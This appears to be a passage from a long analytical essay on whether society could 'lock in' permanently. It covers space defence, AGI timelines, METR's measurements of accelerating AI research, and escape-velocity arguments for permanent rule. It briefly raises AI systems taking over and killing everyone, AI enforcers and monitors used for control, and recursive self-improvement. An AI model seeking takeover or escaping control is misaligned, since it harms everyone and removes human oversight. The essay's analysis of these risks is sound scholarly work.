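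Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would spend far less than its attacker, and that an attacker seeking resources would lose more than it gained. The critic thinks this is probably right despite the errors in the reasoning. Poor focusing also helps defenders by making it harder for attackers to study their targets from a distance.

A civilisation that disperses for safety still loses some efficiency, and it cannot pack its computers closely enough to build the fastest possible minds. If the most productive structures are also the easiest to hit, the output lost by avoiding them should count as part of *D*, which makes *r* smaller than an estimate based on energy alone.

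Millidge expects defenders to have only a small advantage over shorter distances, such as between neighbouring star systems or between factions in one galaxy. This matters for MacAskill's argument, written for Forethought, that whoever holds star systems at the start could keep them indefinitely if the systems are strongly defence-dominant. An *r* slightly above 1 would protect a star system against one equal neighbour, but not against three or four working together.

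### What could overturn the advantage

All of this assumes no large surprises in physics. If wormholes were possible, for example, an attacker could send a small probe carrying one end of a wormhole and then bring an army through it. The defender could use wormholes too, so it isn't obvious which side they would favour. But nobody can rule out such discoveries, and they would remove the delays that give the Milky Way most of its supposed advantage.

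The argument also depends on assuming that the two sides are equally strong. The critic in *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* thinks this makes it circular, since real opponents are usually unequal. That seems too harsh, because two civilisations that had both invented everything could easily have similar technology, and the analysis would then show how distance affects a conflict between them. But they might still differ greatly in size, and before technological maturity one could be centuries ahead of the other.

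Surprise attacks are most dangerous early on. As Wiblin emphasises, the defensive advantage belongs to a civilisation that has already spread out and prepared, and ours has done neither. The Earth's position is predictable millions of years ahead, so anyone with a powerful enough laser would know where to aim it. The first settlers of the solar system would also live close to their rivals, on or near bodies that can't move out of the way. So even if cheap defence eventually protects everybody, it may not protect the people who hold power when settlement begins.

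A distant civilisation could also attack using only information. It could broadcast plans for a useful machine that secretly served the sender, or an argument designed to change its listeners' values. This would take almost no resources, and the message would travel at the speed of light. Millidge leaves out persuasion and espionage, and assumes that each civilisation is unified and constantly corrects its own errors. He expects defenders to beat hackers in the long run because the mathematics of encryption favours them. A civilisation could also refuse to run any program it received while continuing to watch for missiles. But persuasion is a particular danger to a society that wants permanence, because it could change the society's values even if the society kept all its territory.

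Weapons that destroy without conquering are perhaps the most serious omission. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists three that might be able to destroy a galaxy-sized civilisation: self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay. Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. In vacuum decay, space would collapse into a lower-energy state, and the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Nobody knows whether anyone could cause it. The reader of Carlsmith's talk who gave defenders in space an 80% chance of having the advantage also gave about a 40% chance that somebody could cause vacuum decay.

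Such a weapon wouldn't win territory, so *r* doesn't measure the danger. JordanStone argues that the risk adds up over time and across many independent groups, any of which might use one by accident or on purpose. For an even chance that no group uses one in a billion years, the groups' yearly probabilities must add up to no more than 7 in 10 billion. With 1,000 independent governments, that is an average of at most 7 in 10 trillion each.

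Sandberg thinks that even vacuum decay would be a local problem on the largest scale, because the expansion of space would carry distant regions away before the decay reached them. Another suggestion is to send AI monitors with every group of settlers to stop them from building such weapons. That might work, but the monitors would be a civilisation-wide authority over at least one subject. If many independent governments can be safe only under a common enforcer, the argument from cheap defence depends on part of the argument from world government.

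### Secure borders and what happens inside them

If defence did turn out to be cheap and stayed that way, territory would change hands only through trade, gifts and inheritance, but the societies holding it could still change. For most of its history the United States was, as Jervis notes, relatively self-sufficient and secure from invasion. In that time it fought a civil war, abolished slavery and gave women the vote. An observer in 1800 who correctly predicted that no foreign power would conquer the country could not have deduced any of these changes from that.

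MacAskill's argument is mainly about who gets which star systems. He describes several ways of dividing them up, such as giving each one to whoever arrives first, auctioning them or following some agreed principle. If they went to whoever arrived first, the strongest groups at the time would get most of them, and if they were auctioned, the richest would. If the owners could then hold them forever, the initial division would have permanent effects. This is a good argument for persistent path-dependence, but it supports permanent *values* only if the owners also keep the same values or design successors who will.

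Secure borders do help with that, since a government that no rival can invade is freer to impose control. MacAskill also points out that a single country could use AI to enforce a constitution within its own territory, and that this could last if the country kept its share of global power. Hanson's second condition provides the security, but each locality would still need loyal enforcers, aims that don't drift and rulers who want permanence.

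Cheap defence could even make internal control harder, because it also protects rebels. The earlier formula applies to a breakaway province as well as to a small country. If *r* is 9 throughout a government's territory, rebels who control more than a tenth of its military resources can hold out against the rest. If *r* is 999, they need only just over a thousandth. A permanent government therefore wants defence to be cheap at its borders and expensive inside them. It might get this if its enemies are in another galaxy and its rebels are close by, or if loyal AI can stop a rebellion before the rebels control anything. But anyone who argues that defence is always cheap in space has to explain how a government there would keep control of its own settlements.

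The size of the locality creates a similar difficulty, because secure borders and close control are each plausible on some scale, but it is harder to find a scale on which both are. Messages can cross the inner part of a star system within hours, so one government could probably rule it closely, but Millidge expects a star system's defensive advantage to be small. A galaxy has the strongest defences, but it is far too large for one capital to govern directly. The defence he recommends, billions of separate habitats that keep changing course, would also multiply the places where aims could drift.

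Even with secure borders, most places might not lock in. Suppose 1,000 localities have perfectly secure borders and each has a 20% chance of developing a permanent government. If the chances are independent, about 200 will lock in, and it is practically certain that most will stay open to change. The rest might lock in over a much longer time. If each open locality had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of locking in, half of them would do so within about 69,000 years. But they would lock in at different times and with different values, and no single event would have decided the outcome for all of them.

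The result changes if all the localities have the same founder. A government that sent out every expedition could give each one the same laws and the same AI to enforce them. There might then be a 20% chance that all 1,000 lock in and an 80% chance that none do. Cheap defence would help preserve the founder's choices, but the founder would first need enough control over everyone else to decide who left and on what terms.

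## Why would it happen soon rather than eventually?

If there is a fixed chance every year that society enters a state it can never leave, it will almost certainly enter one in the end, however small the chance is. With a yearly chance of *q*, the probability that this has happened within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*,

which approaches 1 as *T* grows. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this a solid reason to expect society to stabilise some of its features eventually.

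The chance has to stay fairly steady, though. If it started at 1 in 1,000 a year and halved every century, society would have about an 82% chance of never locking in at all. The three authors reply that if every stable state becomes permanently very unlikely, that suggests some minimal stabilisation has already happened. A constitution that ruled out dictatorship forever would be an example. But this is lock-in only in the broad sense, and it could leave nearly everything else open.

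The argument also gives very little reason to expect lock-in by any particular date. If the yearly chance of lock-in were constant, it would have to be at least about 1 in 107 for lock-in before 2100 to be more likely than not, and nothing in the argument supports a chance that high.

### If society can get out again

The argument assumes that there is no exit. Suppose instead that an open society has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of locking in, and a locked-in society has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of opening up again. In the long run, the share of time that society spends locked in is

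0.001/(0.001 + 0.0001) = 91%.

If each lock-in lasted 10,000 years on average, with about 1,000 years of openness before the next, someone who visited at a random date in the far future would probably find a society that looked frozen. But over a billion years there would be about 91,000 separate lock-ins, perhaps with a different ruler each time, and the chance that any particular one lasted even a million years would be effectively zero. So a forecaster could correctly predict that the future will usually be locked in without knowing what it will be like.

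Suppose that one lock-in in every hundred is permanent. Society would go through a hundred lock-ins on average before it reached a permanent one, which would take about 1.1 million years. As long as some arrangement really is permanent, this supports the claim that society will eventually lock in for good, but not that it will do so soon.

Karnofsky suggested that digital people could bring lock-in sooner by living much faster than humans. If they ran at a hundred times human speed for 50 years, they would live through 5,000 years of history, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of lock-in per experienced year would add up to more than 99%. But exits from lock-in would also come sooner. A 1 in 10,000 chance of exit per experienced year is about 1 in 100 per calendar year, so the average lock-in would last about a century. A lock-in that lasted a billion calendar years would have to survive 100 billion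 years of its inhabitants' experience.

### Why the chance might be about to jump

People who expect lock-in soon usually think that its yearly chance has been close to zero for all of history and is about to rise sharply. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives several reasons, and the main one is AGI. In August 2025, he cited forecasts from the site Metaculus that gave AGI, on one definition, a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. The AI-run institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe require AGI, so that sort of lock-in can't begin before AGI arrives.

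AGI might then greatly speed up invention. In a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described a world in which AI produces at least a century's worth of new technology in a decade, and asked listeners to imagine the same speed-up starting in 1925. The atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted a little over a day. Satellites, the hydrogen bomb, the internet, decolonisation and the rise and fall of communism would have fitted into the same ten years. MacAskill thinks the real speed-up could be larger, perhaps a thousand years of progress in a decade, while people and institutions would still make decisions at the usual speed.

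A burst like this would make the technologies of control arrive sooner and give governments a respectable reason to use them. Surveillance that could stop somebody from making a bioweapon could also catch people plotting against the government. MacAskill expects those in power to have strong incentives to build such systems, at least as a temporary measure.

But a burst of change would also endanger whoever was in power. The empires Ciliberti studied ended at a rate of about 1 in 298 per year. If a decade brought a century's worth of upheaval, and the risk of collapse rose in proportion, a government would have about a 29% chance of falling in that decade. The burst might produce several short-lived attempts at permanence before one succeeded.

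Progress would also be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could race ahead, since they need little except thinking and computing, but new drugs would still have to go through human trials. MacAskill's example is a proper trial of how early diet affects lifespan, which would take about 70 years however clever the researchers were. Treatments for ageing would have the same problem, so rulers might not know for decades whether theirs worked.

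They might not have to know, because expecting to live indefinitely would be enough to change their incentives. Suppose a ruler has a 1% chance each year of losing power, and could halve that risk by spending a great deal. If she expects to die in 20 years, halving the risk raises her expected time in power from about 18.1 years to 19.0. If she doesn't expect to age, it raises her expected time in power from 100 years to 200. MacAskill adds that such rulers would have superintelligent advisers to explain how to stay in power for as long as they liked.

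### An early start in space

Space settlement could also begin surprisingly early. Drawing on *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, MacAskill writes that the Sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build an industry at its destination, along with radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

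In an hour, the Sun puts out as much energy as humanity would use in about 2 billion years at the present rate, so somebody would first need to build an enormous number of solar collectors in space to capture it. A smaller start would take much less energy. The energy humanity now uses in a year could send about 40,000 one-kilogram probes to other stars at half the speed of light, assuming perfect efficiency and ignoring the energy needed to slow them down.

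However, a faster probe that leaves later can arrive first. A probe that travels at half the speed of light takes 2,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light-years away. A rival travelling at 99% of the speed of light could leave almost 990 years later and still get there first. Once probes are that fast, no later invention can shorten the trip by more than about ten years, so probes will mostly arrive in the order they left. If the first arrivals can then hold what they reach, as the argument from easy defence requires, a race in one century could settle who owns much of the galaxy.

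Claiming stars early would settle less about how they are used than about who owns them. In MacAskill's example, telescopes let people at home send new instructions after the probes have left, so a group could claim a million stars this century and take another thousand years to decide how to use them.

### What the measurements of late 2026 show

Evidence about the speed of AI progress is much better than it was when Karnofsky and Hanson argued about lock-in in 2021. The most detailed recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved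 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the trend.

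Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) lists several of METR's caveats. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier work. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, pointed out in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR didn't think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. But METR did think the pace could increase further.

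In full recursive self-improvement, AI develops its own successors without human help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts this perhaps less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, or that developers could stop.

The faster pace matters a lot for predicting when AGI will arrive. Someone who thought it was ten years away at the old pace should now expect it in about five, or between 3.6 and 6.7 years using the ends of METR's interval. The pace matters much less for whether lock-in will happen this century. If you already gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, becoming certain that it will would raise your probability of AI-enabled lock-in this century by only about a ninth, unless the earlier date also changed your view of what happens afterwards.

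None of these measurements concern permanence. METR measured how quickly one company's models were improving. It didn't try to find out whether an AI would keep the same aims for a million years, whether any government would want it to, or whether rivals could stop it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This counts slightly against a permanent lead, because if competitors could catch up by reading about Anthropic's methods, its advantage may be hard to keep.

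Mowshowitz thinks such a rapid transition would probably kill everyone, which would count as lock-in on the broad definitions. But if AIs took over, the world wouldn't necessarily have permanent rulers or fixed values, since the AIs could keep competing with each other or their values could drift.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A government might not need the technology for permanent rule when it starts. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can make themselves secure for only ten years. They use those ten years to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. If they can keep this up indefinitely, they have reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a similar example, in which a dictator secures ten years in power and then 20 more, during which AGI arrives and makes the dictatorship permanent.

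Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give three reasons it would be easier to begin this way. The rulers don't have to commit all the resources for stability at once, they can learn how to build more stable AI as they go, and they don't have to decide at the beginning what they want to make permanent. A group unsure of its values could start by only keeping the peace, then gradually become less willing to change as it made up its mind over the following centuries.

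A group's control can grow in scope as well as duration. MacAskill suggests that a group might first secure only its own position and start locking in particular laws later. He thinks the American Founding Fathers may have already begun such a process. Their liberal values have lasted in a recognisable form for about 250 years, and might last far longer if the United States were the first to build superintelligence and used AI to enforce institutions based on those values.

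If each period is twice as long as the one before, the total after *n* periods is

10 × (2^*n* − 1) years.

It takes 27 periods to pass a billion years. That sounds manageable, but the government has to get through every one of them.

| Chance of failure in each period | Chance of surviving all 27 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 134 million |
| 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 2% | 58% |
| 1% | 76% |
| 10% in the first period, then half as much each time | 81% |

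The first row shows the chance under J. R. Gott's rule, by which anything has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. To have an even chance of surviving all 27 periods, the government must keep the failure rate to about 2.5% per period.

A constant 2% risk per period is hard to maintain because the periods get so long. The rulers have to halve their yearly risk every time their rule doubles in length, and keep doing so for hundreds of millions of years. The last period lasts about 670 million years, so a 2% chance of failure over it means a yearly risk of about 3 in 100 billion. If each secure period let the rulers secure one ten times as long, nine periods would be enough, and even with a 10% chance of failure in each, the government would have about a 39% chance of surviving.

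Past governments haven't behaved like this. At the rate for Ciliberti's empires, the chance of failure would be 3% in the first period, 42% in the fifth and 99% in the eighth. Scheffer and colleagues found that for young states the yearly risk rises. The American example is only in its fifth period, and it is easy to pick out because it survived. So the idea depends on new technology letting rulers, for the first time, use the security they have now to gain proportionally more of it later.

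They would also have to keep wanting to. MacAskill asks why anyone who had secured power for a while wouldn't secure it for a little longer, since giving it up might seem reckless if fascists could take over later. A fascist government would have the same worry about liberals. This explains well why rulers cling to power, but it works best for a ruler who answers to nobody. If voters could end the arrangement after each period and did so 5% of the time, it would have only a 25% chance of lasting a billion years, even if nothing else went wrong.

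Escape velocity makes an early start more plausible. MacAskill thinks it is probably already achievable, since AGI may arrive within the time that a government could secure by ordinary means. But an early start may not settle much this century. Periods of 10, 20 and 40 years add up to 70, so a government that began around now would have completed three of them by the end of the century. With a constant 2% chance of failure in each period, its chance of reaching a billion years would have risen only from 58% to 62%. If the chance of failure began at 10% and halved each period, it would have risen from 81% to more than 97%. How much this century settles therefore depends on how quickly the risk falls, which nobody has measured for any institution.

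### Is this an unusually influential time?

MacAskill used to be much more sceptical that anything so important was about to happen. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that "we live during the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) turned this into the claim that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live, and argued that this was quite unlikely.

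By "influential" he meant how much expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of money or effort directly, instead of investing it for later. This matters for charity because a fund earning a real return of 5% a year would be about 17,000 times larger after 200 years, so someone who cares about the far future needs a good reason to spend now. An earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), separates this question from the view that the far future matters most, since you could hold that view and still conclude that you should save.

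His first argument was about starting probabilities. If there are 100 trillion people still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that chance to 1 in 10 takes evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about 10 million. He estimated that a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about three. The arguments for an imminent lock-in were informal and had faced little criticism from outsiders, and he didn't see how they could be millions of times stronger evidence than such a trial.

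MacAskill also thought the claim was "fishy". If you deal a pack you believed was shuffled and the cards come out in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled it. If you conclude that you live at the most important moment in history, you should likewise suspect your reasoning. Events around us are more vivid than events in the distant past or future, and people who want the world to take a danger more seriously have a motive to exaggerate it. MacAskill's example is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rest of China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The Qin did unite China in 221 BCE, but their dynasty fell about 15 years later. The office of emperor long outlived the dynasty, though, so Li Si wasn't entirely wrong about the moment's importance.

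MacAskill's second argument was that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the far future didn't know about most of the dangers to humanity and couldn't have done anything about them. That person would have done better to pass their money on to us. By the same reasoning, we should expect our successors to know more than we do, so perhaps we should pass our money on to them.

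Andreas Mogensen's reply, *The hinge of history hypothesis*, rejects both arguments and objects that the first depends on stating the claim in an untraditional way. This objection seems fair, since Parfit was talking about the next few centuries, while MacAskill was asking about people alive today and acknowledged that his version was bolder. But the bolder version is useful for the question of timing. MacAskill pointed out that the usual reasons for thinking our time is special, such as living early in history, on a single planet and during rapid growth, would apply about equally to any time in the next few centuries. They make it more plausible that lock-in will come by, say, 2500, but don't show that it will come by 2100.

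His scepticism was also about influence, which is not quite the same question as whether the future will lock in. He imagined a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole course of history but had no way to know it. That person lived at a pivotal time but wasn't influential in the sense he meant. Similarly, this century could permanently settle who rules without the people living through it knowing which choices mattered.

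In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill explained why he had changed his mind. He had been informally comparing two ways of forecasting. One assumes that broad trends will continue and that our time is probably ordinary. The other looks at the mechanisms behind the trends. In his view, some people who used the second had been consistently right about the coronavirus pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become much better, with well-documented trends in computing power and algorithms, and benchmarks that tested whether models could do machine-learning research.

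Another reason is that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. Spending that began at 1% of the economy and doubled its share every year would reach 64% after six years and couldn't double again. If scaling up investment is going to produce AGI, it will probably do so during that growth. This is the best argument that the next few years are special, as opposed to the next few centuries. But if AGI hasn't arrived by the time the growth in spending slows, progress towards it may slow too.

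MacAskill wished he had kept track of the forecasts more formally, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, don't share many of his current views. Using that track record to argue for lock-in is also difficult because all of his examples were predictions that came true or failed within a few years. Being right about vaccines shows that someone understands how quickly technology can move, but it is very weak evidence that they can predict what will last for a billion years. His old complaint that the evidence was informal still applies to predictions of permanence, though no longer to the pace of AI progress, which METR and others now measure.

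### What it means for a third of the uncertainty to go

MacAskill's most precise statement about timing is his estimate that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. This is consistent with a third of the future being fixed by 2100, or with a one in three chance of lock-in, but it doesn't imply either, although it is easy to misread that way.

Suppose that the future will turn out either well or badly, and that each is equally likely today. If there is a one in three chance that events before 2100 settle which it will be, and otherwise they change nothing, the expected variance of the outcome falls by a third. It also falls by a third if events are certain to move the chance of a good future from 50% to either about 79% or about 21%, with each equally likely. In the second case, this century makes an enormous difference to how the future will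 probably go, but nothing has locked in, because even a future with a 79% chance of turning out well has about a one in five chance of turning out badly.

Some of the reduction might come from learning about things that were never up to us. If scientists discovered in 2090 that nobody could ever travel to another star, the range of futures we consider possible would shrink a great deal. But the laws of nature would always have ruled out such travel, whatever anyone did this century. MacAskill's argument is about events that could have gone differently, so such discoveries shouldn't count towards his third.

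He attributes most of the reduction to things other than extinction or AI taking over, so these must account for more than a sixth of today's variance. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill later co-wrote, calls lock-in this century "reasonably likely", and at least as likely as extinction. For anyone who thinks extinction is improbable, that comparison sets only a low minimum for the probability of lock-in. Since value depends on some features of the world much more than others, a single decision about the legal rights of digital minds could account for much of the reduction while leaving governments, religions and borders as changeable as ever.
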